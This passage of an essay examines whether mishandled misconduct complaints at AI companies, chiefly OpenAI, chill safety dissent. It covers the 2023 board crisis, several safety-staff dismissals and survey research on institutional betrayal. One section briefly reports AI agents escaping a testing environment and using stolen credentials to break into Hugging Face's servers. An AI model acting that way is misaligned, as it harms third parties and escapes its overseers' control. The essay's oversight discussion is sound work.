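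Toner's own complaint involved an open disagreement about safety. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Sutskever no longer supported Altman by then, but he has said under oath that he also thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper.

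Altman denies trying to mislead anyone. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings", said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and criticized how the board handled his removal. He was more apologetic in an April 2026 blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*, where he wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict averse" or of handling himself badly in the conflict with the board.

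If the allegations are true, they fit the common-cause view well, because the same habit of telling people whatever suited the moment would have damaged both Altman's dealings with his executives and a safety check. Sutskever made a similar connection when he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence.

The evidence about the safety check is thin, however. Sutskever has acknowledged under oath that what he wrote about it came from Murati, that he never asked the lawyer concerned, and that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. The memo and Murati's testimony therefore both rely on her account on this point. Murati and Sutskever have also founded AI companies since leaving, and Musk owns another competitor.

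Schizer, a governance expert, told the court that a nonprofit board cannot accept it if a chief executive releases a model without a safety review and falsely says that it needed none. He was assuming that Musk's lawyer could prove those facts (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### The law firm's review

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, under a reshaped board. In December, a special committee of that board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents.

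When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. It did not release a full report, as O'Brien and Hadero noted at the time. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker found in 2026 that the review had produced no written report, so there may have been none to release. Outsiders therefore know the findings only from the company's summary.

According to the summary, trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, and the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for removing him. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion". They had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest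 policy and created the anonymous hotline that employees now use.

The summary leaves open whether the directors were right to remove Altman. Its statement that his conduct did not mandate removal means the directors could have kept him, but they may still have had good reasons not to. "A breakdown in trust" is equally consistent with a dishonest chief executive and with suspicious directors. If this had been an ordinary misconduct complaint, both sides could fairly object to how it was handled, because the accused was punished without a hearing and the accusers never got a public finding on whether their allegations were true.

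OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the review and about two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the directors' independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

The summary also contains the best evidence in this case for the separate-problems view. WilmerHale found that the directors' decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. On this account, they removed Altman because they had stopped trusting him, not because of a dispute about a dangerous model.

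I doubt that the two problems are so separate. A board learns most of what it knows about a product from the chief executive, so directors who can't rely on the chief executive's word can't rely on assurances about safety either. One of the board's complaints concerned both candour and a product launch. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board.

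### What the crisis says about power and silence

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in the trial, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

Farrow and Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, found many smaller acts that accumulated over a long time, but no single decisive one. Farrow also thinks the old board handled the dismissal badly and explained it too little. Altman talked to them about being a people pleaser and having changed over time.

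Some testimony supports the idea that concentrated power keeps people quiet. Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear if he found out. Whether or not that fear was fair to Altman, a co-founder with a board seat held back a misconduct claim for a long time because of who had power. However, he was holding back a complaint about conduct rather than a warning about a model.

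The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but the staff opposed the decision and it was reversed within a week. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dismissal under the present directors, who she thinks are pressing harder for returns to investors. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on how the board's audit committee handles possible conflicts of interest, including his. If the shared cause is a board that can't hold its chief executive to account, a new hotline does not remove it, because the most serious reports still go to that board.

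The employees' reaction is harder to fit into any of the views. Just after their directors accused the chief executive of a lack of candour, about nine in ten employees took his side. The directors had given them little evidence, and many employees had jobs and shares to protect. An accusation from someone in authority evidently doesn't always convince staff that a leader is bad.

Even people who believed the accusations did not always act on them. Murati thought Altman had deceived her, yet she pressed the directors to justify his dismissal and wanted him to stay, because she feared the company would collapse. Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing the letter that called for Altman's return. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realizing that the outcome depended on her. Murati says she knew throughout that she had to provide stability.

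None of this testimony shows whether OpenAI's researchers became less willing to raise safety concerns after Altman's return. Even a count of their reports would be hard to interpret, because within four months the company had replaced most of its board, reinstated a chief executive it had publicly accused, and opened a new reporting channel. Any of these changes could have affected how many people came forward.

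## The view that misconduct procedures can suppress dissent

The fourth view is that a better complaints procedure can suppress dissent, whereas on the first three it either encourages dissent or makes no difference to it. A misconduct procedure lets managers investigate and dismiss a named person and restrict what everyone else says about the case. Managers could use these powers against someone who objects to a launch. Even if they use them honestly, colleagues may become more careful about what they say.

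This view combines three claims, and someone could accept one and reject the others. An accusation can be a pretext for removing a dissenter. Secrecy about the reasons for a dismissal can frighten colleagues even when the dismissal is justified. Strict rules on speech and information can make people guarded even if the organization never dismisses anyone.

### Pretexts

A pretext is a reason an employer gives to hide the real one, and it can be true. Most people who stay in a job for years break some rule, such as by forwarding a document to someone who shouldn't have it, keeping access to a folder they no longer need, or losing their temper in a meeting. If managers usually overlook such things but fire a critic for them, the critic did break a rule, but that isn't why the critic was fired.

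An accusation of misconduct would suit a manager who wanted to suppress dissent. Colleagues can often tell whether a critic is bad at their work, but they can't check the findings of a confidential investigation. The accusation also damages the critic's credibility, so people may take the critic's warnings about a model less seriously.

Critics can lose their jobs at a higher rate than other staff even if a company is not retaliating against them, so counting dismissed critics does not reveal whether it is. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 100 are known critics. In one year, 40 employees share documents without permission. Ten of them are critics, who share more because their work involves outside experts. The company dismisses one in five of the people who shared documents, whatever their opinions, so 2 critics and 6 others lose their jobs. Critics are therefore dismissed at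 three times the rate of other staff, 2 percent compared with about 0.7 percent.

Now suppose the company dismisses 5 of the 10 critics who shared documents, but still only 6 of the 30 other people who did. This looks much more like retaliation. But all five critics broke the rule, and under the company's usual practice about two of them would have been dismissed anyway, though nobody could say which two.

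### Secrecy about the reasons

A company might dismiss a researcher for reading an executive's private messages when the researcher had also objected loudly to a launch. Colleagues who know the reason would learn not to read executives' messages, but those who know only that the researcher objected and then left might learn not to object. If they have heard several rumours about the reason, their safest course is to avoid everything the rumours mention.

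Secrecy can therefore discourage far more than the rule forbids, whatever the managers' motives. A company that acted fairly can't easily dispel the impression that it retaliated, because a company that had retaliated would issue the same denial.

A company can explain its rule without disclosing the details of a misconduct case. For example, it can tell staff that they may discuss test results with specific outside groups, but not unreleased model designs. Staff then know what they can safely do, and the company has disclosed nothing about a particular person. This only works if the company's rule is that clear.

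### Guardedness

Rules can also discourage candour even when nobody is dismissed. A safety researcher who wants a second opinion on a strange test result may have to describe an unreleased model to an outside expert. If the definition of sensitive information is vague and the penalty is dismissal, the researcher will probably share less or not ask. Rules on how colleagues treat each other could have a similar effect. Someone who fears a bullying complaint may soften a review of a flawed experiment until its author misses the point. But bullying also silences people, so a rule against it may free more people in junior roles to speak than it restrains in senior ones.

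Former OpenAI staff have complained for some years about restrictions on publishing. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Two months later Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left after more than six years to work with fewer constraints. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that the company kept tightening its control over what he could publish.

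The complaints later extended to economics. Windows Central, summarizing a WIRED report, quotes a farewell message in which the economic researcher Tom Cunningham said his team was "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo.

These accounts suggest that some researchers felt restricted in what they could tell the public. They provide much less evidence about whether researchers held back from telling a manager that a model was dangerous, which requires no publication. The accounts also don't involve misconduct procedures, but they are relevant because a company can treat a breach of its information rules as misconduct. Researchers may therefore fear discipline even for ordinary conversations with outsiders.

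### The case for confidentiality and discipline

A person who reports harassment may not want the whole office to know what happened. Witnesses may refuse to talk if their statements will be shared, and someone cleared by the investigation should be able to return to work without every colleague having read the allegation. Employers often give these reasons for declining to explain a case, as the Centre for Effective Altruism has done.

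Restrictions on information can serve safety as well. Details of an unreleased model or a security failure could help an attacker, and a company will give outside evaluators less access if it can't trust the people who deal with them. A company with a good reason to restrict such information also needs a way to enforce the restriction.

Someone who correctly warns that a model is dangerous can still harass a colleague. If criticizing a launch protected people from discipline, anyone who expected a misconduct complaint against them would have a reason to criticize a launch before it was filed.

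Being too ready to suspect a pretext can also harm complainants. Suppose a well-liked safety researcher bullies an assistant. If colleagues try to protect safety concerns by assuming that every accusation against a critic comes from managers who want the critic gone, the assistant may expect them to side with the researcher and decide not to complain. This risk is probably greatest in AI safety organizations, where many staff see themselves as critics of the industry.

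Confidentiality can justify withholding a complainant's name or the contents of a message. It seems a weaker reason for withholding the accusation from the accused or refusing to tell staff what the rule is.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

As OpenAI's vice president of product policy, Ryan Beiermeister led the team that developed rules and safeguards for how people use the company's products. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had earlier opposed such a feature but now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. Altman described it as one example of giving adults more freedom.

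Most of the public detail about what happened next comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to Landymore's retelling of it in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed the plan. She also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak and that the company could not keep adult content away from teenagers well enough. An advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the release.

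OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, which she denied to the Journal. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised, and that she had made valuable contributions to the company.

Landymore, who is openly suspicious of OpenAI, notes that Beiermeister had started a peer-mentorship programme for women in early 2025 and hints that it was connected to the accusation. This is a guess, because neither Landymore nor TechSpot reports what the alleged discrimination was.

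The case is hard to judge from outside because a fair dismissal would look the same as an unfair one. If the accusation was true and serious, OpenAI may have done what people who want better complaint handling usually want, which is to act against senior staff, including valued ones. If it was false or trivial, the company may have used a discrimination complaint to get rid of an executive who objected to a product. In either case, the colleague who complained has an interest in privacy.

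Her former team might have drawn the second conclusion even if the first was correct. However, neither account describes how her colleagues reacted or whether anyone stopped objecting to the adult mode, so although the case shows how a misconduct complaint could suppress dissent, it is not evidence that this one did.

### The dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni

The second OpenAI case followed a serious safety failure. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI allowed METR and another safety research organization, Redwood Research, to examine its internal records, and they reported in late August on the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour.

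Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation. Balesni also worked on it, and on an effort to get AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can check for dangerous intentions by reading a model's written reasoning. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

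The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed all three. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Journal's story was about an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

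On October 8 the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In the letter and in separate posts, each described the reasons they had been given.

- Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he got no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
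- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The letter adds that messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any and called the firings "pretextual", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter says that board members and top executives knew about his work with other companies, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing materials.

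Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about less monitorable model designs, and said the article had harmed their work. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

Much of their argument is about unclear rules. They wrote that no one had run an investigation like the Hugging Face one before, and that OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on. They said they had followed the norms of the time, and that a sudden dismissal for conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier left everyone at the company "guessing where the line is". In a post, Wang warned remaining staff that "you could be next, without being told why".

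The letter asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its most capable models and to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. It also asked the company to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and to provide written rules on how employees may work with those groups.

OpenAI denied retaliating. In a public statement on October 9, it said that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that it gave no more specific reason. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each of the three had broken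 policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that it said staff received on October 7, the day before the letter appeared. In the memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the firings.

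The two sides agree that at least some of the case concerned information. They disagree about whether the researchers had permission, how serious the breaches were, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for them. OpenAI describes several violations by each person, but Korbak says it gave him only one reason. Either the company told him less than it had found, or his account is incomplete.

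The evidence of a chilling effect is indirect. The researchers had already left when they wrote that their former colleagues were afraid, and they named no one who had withheld a concern. They may have heard from people inside, but they also had an interest in showing that their dismissal had done wider damage. Forlini reports that staff at OpenAI were still debating the firings. But it is easier to argue about a colleague's dismissal, especially when many others are doing so, than to tell a manager that a launch is unsafe.

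A warning such as Wang's can also frighten people, whether or not OpenAI treated her unfairly. Dismissed employees who speak out may therefore discourage the people they want to protect, but if they keep quiet, their colleagues have only the company's account.

### What happened afterwards

OpenAI kept working with METR, although the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal to end that work. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside assessors to work inside the company.

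Their fear that outsiders would get less access than Altman had promised was better founded. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

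Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September.

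These rules partly meet the letter's request, because an employee who reads them knows how to approach an assessor. But an employee who isn't on the approved list knows that OpenAI will hear about the approach. That may be reasonable security for a company with valuable secrets, and no public information connects it to the October dismissals. It would still discourage employees who don't trust their managers from going to an outsider instead.

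### Telling a pretext from a justified dismissal

Timing is the most obvious evidence that a dismissal was meant to suppress dissent, but it is easy to overrate because someone who objects often will nearly always have objected recently. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister within about three months of announcing the adult mode, and the three researchers about a month after METR's report. The researchers also had the most opportunity to break the information rules when they had the most contact with outsiders. The date each investigation began would be more useful evidence. If Beiermeister's colleague complained before she opposed the adult mode, the complaint is less likely to have been a pretext for dismissing her, although managers could still have revived an old complaint.

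Comparable cases are better evidence. In the invented example above, comparing the share of rule-breakers in each group who lost their jobs revealed possible retaliation. The three researchers would best be compared with someone outside safety work, perhaps an engineer who sent similar documents to a business partner without permission. If that engineer got a warning, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated the researchers differently.

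OpenAI has dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Aschenbrenner has since said that he had written a memo criticizing the company's cybersecurity and had refused to sign the staff letter against the board. These earlier dismissals might show that OpenAI enforces its rules consistently, or that it repeatedly uses them against safety researchers. Only cases from other parts of the company could show which.

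Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing, which allows another kind of rough comparison. A company that dismissed everyone who spoke up about safety would have had to dismiss all of them. But a company could discourage critics by removing only a few prominent ones, because the rest could infer that they might be removed too.

Written reasons help because they record what the accusation was at a particular date. An employer who gives reasons only in a meeting can change them later, and an employee can misremember or misreport them. If the written reasons named the document, the recipient and the rule, someone could also check them. Wang's account should be especially easy to check, because her request to IT and her message to the executive would have left records. OpenAI's policies at the time of the investigation and Balesni's messages to his managers would show a good deal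 about whether the other two had permission. OpenAI presumably holds most of this evidence, and the researchers may not be able to publish what they have without breaking the rules again.

An independent decision-maker matters most when the person accused has criticized senior people. Under OpenAI's ordinary procedure, the investigator decides the discipline with "the appropriate manager", who might be someone the accused has argued with. A more independent process would leave the decision to someone with no stake in the dispute, who could hear the accused, see comparable cases and reverse a dismissal. Balesni, for example, says that board members and top executives knew about his work, so the people best placed to confirm his account may be the most senior people in the company.

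OpenAI prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns, as AIWI notes, and whistleblower law forbids some of it. But outsiders have not seen the evidence needed to judge whether OpenAI follows its policy or whether its denials are true. The researchers' accounts are more specific than OpenAI's, and some of their details should be verifiable. This makes them more useful, though not necessarily true, since a former employee can choose which details to share while an employer may have to keep them confidential.

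The public evidence does not establish a pretext in either case. The October dismissals better support the claim about secrecy, because OpenAI left its staff to choose between a general accusation and three detailed denials. Even researchers who believed OpenAI's account could not have learned from its public statements which conversations with METR would have counted as misconduct.

### Where the four views disagree

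The four views lead to different answers on three practical questions.

| View | Do workers generalize from one kind of complaint to another? | Does mending one system mend the other? | Do stricter misconduct procedures raise or lower candour about safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled misconduct silences safety concerns | Yes, because both kinds reveal how leaders treat people who bring bad news | Yes, if staff learn that complaints now end fairly | Raise it, if the organization applies them to powerful people |
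| The two problems are separate | Hardly at all | No | Neither |
| The two problems share a cause | Perhaps, but both would occur even if they didn't | Only if the repair also changes the leadership | Neither, while the same leaders control them |
| Misconduct procedures can suppress dissent | Yes, especially when the accused is a critic or the reasons are secret | It depends on the repair, and some repairs do harm | Lower it, if the rules are vague or managers can choose whom to punish |

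Some of the disagreement in the last column arises because "stricter" can mean two things. A procedure can be strict with the organization, by requiring a prompt investigation, written reasons and an appeal. People who worry about mishandled harassment and people who worry about pretexts could both support that. A procedure can also be strict with staff, by forbidding more kinds of conduct or requiring less proof before a dismissal. Lowering the standard of proof would probably help some complainants whose harassers left no written evidence, but it would also make it easier to remove a critic on a weak accusation.

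## Research on betrayal, retaliation and silence at work

The four views differ most on whether a mishandled harassment complaint changes what people would say about a dangerous model. Psychologists and management researchers have studied parts of this question since the 1990s, mostly with surveys. They know a good deal about what happens to people who complain of harassment, less about what colleagues learn from it, and much less about whether that affects what colleagues say about other subjects.

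Many findings in this research are correlations. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measurements have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.3, which is fairly high for a workplace survey, therefore accounts for 9 percent of the variation.

### The first measure of institutional betrayal

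To make Freyd's idea of institutional betrayal testable, *Dangerous Safe Havens* (Smith and Freyd, 2013) measured it with an online survey of students at a large public university in the American Northwest. The students signed up without knowing the topic, which makes it less likely that they volunteered because of a grievance. Smith and Freyd analysed the answers of 345 women, 233 of whom reported at least one unwanted sexual experience. Those 233 read a list of seven things an institution might have done, such as covering up the experience, and answered yes or no to each. The betrayal score was the number of yeses.

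Forty-six percent of the 233 women said yes at least once, mostly to questions about the general atmosphere. Fifty said that an institution had made such experiences seem like no big deal, but only nine said that it had responded inadequately, and five that it had punished them for reporting. The study is therefore mostly about institutions that tolerate assault and includes very few mishandled complaints.

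Smith and Freyd then compared the betrayal scores with symptoms such as anxiety and dissociation, a feeling of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings. The correlations were small, from 0.03 to 0.16 across six kinds of symptom. After they accounted for unwanted sexual experiences, betrayal by itself predicted none of the six. They argue that betrayal makes the effect of an assault worse. They report this pattern in the text for four kinds of symptom, but in their results table it is statistically significant (unlikely to be chance) for only two, anxiety and symptoms specific to sexual trauma. The models for the four kinds explained 10 to 17 percent of the variation in symptoms, including the effect of the assaults themselves.

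Freyd claims that people who depend on an institution tend to overlook its betrayals. Women who still belonged to the institution had an average betrayal score of 0.98, compared with 1.08 for women who had left, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because a student who still belongs to a university may not depend on it very much.

Nearly every study using the questionnaire has modified it, and statisticians disagree about whether it measures one thing, two or three (Dufour, 2026, *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire*). In one analysis of 426 people, the questions about failing to prevent violence formed a separate group from those about responding to it. Only the response questions concern complaint handling, so an organization that never received a complaint may still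 have a high total score.

### Betrayal and courage among employees

A decade later, Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2023) became the first to apply the questionnaire to sexual harassment at work, in *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health*. They recruited 805 full-time employees in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Of these, 317 had experienced sexual harassment at work in the past year, defined broadly as anything from sexist remarks to coercion. These 317 answered 12 questions about institutional betrayal and 18 about institutional courage.

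Nearly 55 percent reported at least one act of betrayal and 76 percent reported at least one act of courage, which means many employers must have done both. The correlations with other answers were as follows.

| Outcome | Correlation with betrayal | Correlation with courage |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Commitment to the organization | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| Intention to leave within a year | 0.31 | −0.24 |
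| Avoiding work | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Trust in management | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Symptoms of depression | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Physical symptoms | 0.24 | −0.02 |

The link with leaving supports the idea that an organization can lose dissent because its dissenters resign. Commitment is harder to interpret. A less committed employee may stop bothering to raise concerns, or may raise them more freely because they worry less about annoying the boss.

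The view that mishandled misconduct silences safety concerns assumes that staff speak up less when they trust their leaders less. The zero for trust in management counts against that assumption, but the trust measure may have been flawed. Trust correlated only 0.12 with job satisfaction and 0.15 with commitment, whereas satisfaction and commitment correlated 0.72 with each other. Trust in management is usually more strongly correlated with job satisfaction than that. The zero is therefore weak evidence against the view, but the study also provides no evidence that staff speak up less when they trust their leaders less.

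Betrayal and courage were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08, even though some of the questions are near opposites. The betrayal list includes "covering up the experience" and the courage list includes "not covering up the experience." A likely explanation is that many people never told their employer and could answer "not applicable" to questions on both lists. That would give them low scores on both and hide a negative relationship among everyone else.

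Smidt and colleagues also tested whether courage reduces the effect of betrayal. Among people who had experienced a lot of betrayal, those who had also experienced a lot of courage were more satisfied and more committed, although this pattern explained only about 2 percent more of the variation. They did not find that courage reduced betrayal's effect on the intention to leave. An employer that mishandles a complaint and then tries to make up for it might regain some goodwill, but the employee might still leave.

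### What a single online survey can show

Online surveys reach people whose employers would never let a researcher in. In *Written Testimony of Lilia Cortina* (2016), the psychologist told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that some employers refuse because they are afraid of what researchers will find, or worry that the results will increase their legal liability. Others honestly believe that nobody harasses anyone in their organization.

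A survey like the one by Smidt and colleagues can show how common an experience is among respondents and which experiences go together, but not which came first. An employee who already disliked the company may remember its response as worse than it was. Severe harassment could also explain part of the pattern, because it may lead to both a hostile response and a wish to leave. The analyses of job satisfaction and commitment adjusted for gender, but not for how severe the harassment was.

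All 317 respondents worked full time and answered questions about their current workplace, so the survey largely misses people who resigned over a complaint. It also can't measure a chilling effect, because that would require surveying a complainant's colleagues, and the respondents came from workplaces all over the country.

### What happens to people who complain

Cortina and Magley (2003) surveyed 1,167 public-sector employees in the United States about mistreatment at work, which includes much more than sexual harassment. Two-thirds of those who had spoken out against mistreatment faced some form of retaliation, according to Cortina and Berdahl's review *Sexual Harassment in Organizations*.

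Journalists often give a higher figure, as in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *75 percent of workplace harassment victims who complain face retaliation, study finds*, which covers a 2016 report by an EEOC task force. The task force found that nearly three in four victims never spoke to a supervisor or representative, as a summary by Louisiana State University correctly records, but the article says that roughly three in four did.

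Even two-thirds is a very high rate, but the respondents decided for themselves what counted as retaliation. A manager who dismisses someone for complaining has clearly retaliated, but a colleague who stops inviting that person to lunch may have other reasons. The mistreatment might also have continued if the person had not complained.

Bergman and colleagues (2002) did more to separate the effects of complaining from those of the organization's response. They used survey answers from 6,417 men and women in the US armed forces who had experienced sexual harassment. Reporting it did not improve people's job satisfaction, mental state or health, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers then added to their statistical model whether the organization had provided a remedy, played down the complaint or retaliated, and whether the person was satisfied with the procedure. These factors, rather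 than reporting itself, accounted for the harm.

This supports the basic assumption that the way an organization handles a complaint matters. If complaining hurt people no matter how well the organization responded, a better procedure would achieve little. However, the answers came from one survey, so the order of events in the model is an assumption. Soldiers also can't resign at short notice. They often live where they work, and in that respect they are more like researchers who share houses with colleagues than like most office workers.

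Retaliation can happen without a vindictive manager. *Sexual harassment at work* (Corbett, Warner, Harsey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to recommend a woman for promotion if she had said she had been sexually harassed.

Cortina and Berdahl report that fewer than 25 percent of people who experience harassment file a formal complaint with their employer, and fewer than a third talk informally to a supervisor. They attribute these low rates mainly to fear of blame, disbelief, inaction, retaliation, humiliation and career damage.

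Corbett and colleagues interviewed 30 American workers at length about such decisions. Nearly all lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most worked in services such as restaurants and healthcare. Thirteen had told nobody at work. One man thought that if he complained, the harasser might be removed, but he himself would more probably be put on leave, and he could not afford to lose even a week's wages. Others kept quiet because the harasser seemed to be on good terms with whoever would investigate, a particular problem in small businesses where the harasser was the owner or a close associate.

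An AI researcher can probably afford a week without pay. The worry about who investigates complaints applies much more directly to a nonprofit where everyone reports to the same director. But Corbett and colleagues recruited through advertisements, so they heard from people who wanted to talk about harassment. More than half of the 30 participants had reported it to someone at work, a much higher share than usual.

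These studies show that people who complain often suffer for it, and they explain why many people don't complain. They provide much less evidence about whether someone who complains once and gets a bad response would complain again. Cortina and Berdahl cite a 1998 study by Adams-Roy and Barling in which people often thought their organization was less just after going through a complaint process. Probably few of them would want to go through it again, but this finding is about their opinions, not whether they later complained.

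### What colleagues learn

University research offers the most direct evidence on whether one person's bad experience with reporting deters others from reporting the same type of misconduct. Dufour cites a study in which students who had heard about other students' bad experiences with campus reporting were less likely to report sexual violence themselves. A chilling effect could explain this, but so could existing distrust, because students who already distrust their university may listen to such stories more and remember them better.

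Dufour's own questionnaire measures *fear of institutional betrayal*, the belief that a university will inevitably fail to prevent sexual violence or respond acceptably to it, and that asking the university for help will make things worse. People who have never experienced violence can hold this belief, so researchers can give the questionnaire to a whole student body, whereas the original checklist of betrayals works only with victims. Dufour found her questionnaire reliable in two samples of students. She warns that the fear may persist after a university improves its policies. Staff at an AI company might likewise take a long time to trust a reformed complaints procedure.

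Some employees brush off a colleague's mistreatment, while others wonder, "Am I next?", according to CU Boulder's *How Workplace Mistreatment Hurts More Than Just the Victim* (2023), which describes research by one of the university's business professors. Seeing or hearing about mistreatment can provoke a reaction as strong as experiencing it. These reactions are to the mistreatment itself, which would frighten people even if the employer then dealt with it well.

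Corbett and colleagues interviewed a paramedic who still felt unsafe after a complaint led to the dismissal of the accused man. Another woman on the staff had told a supervisor that a co-worker had raped her. The supervisor did nothing until the woman went to the chief executive, who dismissed the man. "We've heard nothing from management," the paramedic said, and many of the men she worked with spoke badly of the woman who had complained. Her account supports the argument that secrecy can frighten people even after a justified dismissal, but it is one person's account and does not show that she reported less afterwards.

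Encouraging people to come forward can also backfire. Corbett and colleagues cite Bull's 2025 study of the British film and television industry, where workers who had been urged to disclose harassment faced retaliation when they did. Coworkers who noticed the retaliation may have learned to keep quiet.

### From fairness to other kinds of report

Research on ethics programmes comes closer to addressing cross-type spillover because it covers many kinds of problems. In *Organizational justice and ethics program "follow-through"*, Treviño and Weaver (2001) asked employees of four large corporations how fair their company was in general and whether it followed through on its ethics policies. Where employees saw more fairness and more follow-through, they also described less unethical behaviour that harmed the company and greater willingness to report ethical problems to management. The two perceptions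 also interacted, so the influence of an ethics programme depended partly on how fair the company seemed in other respects.

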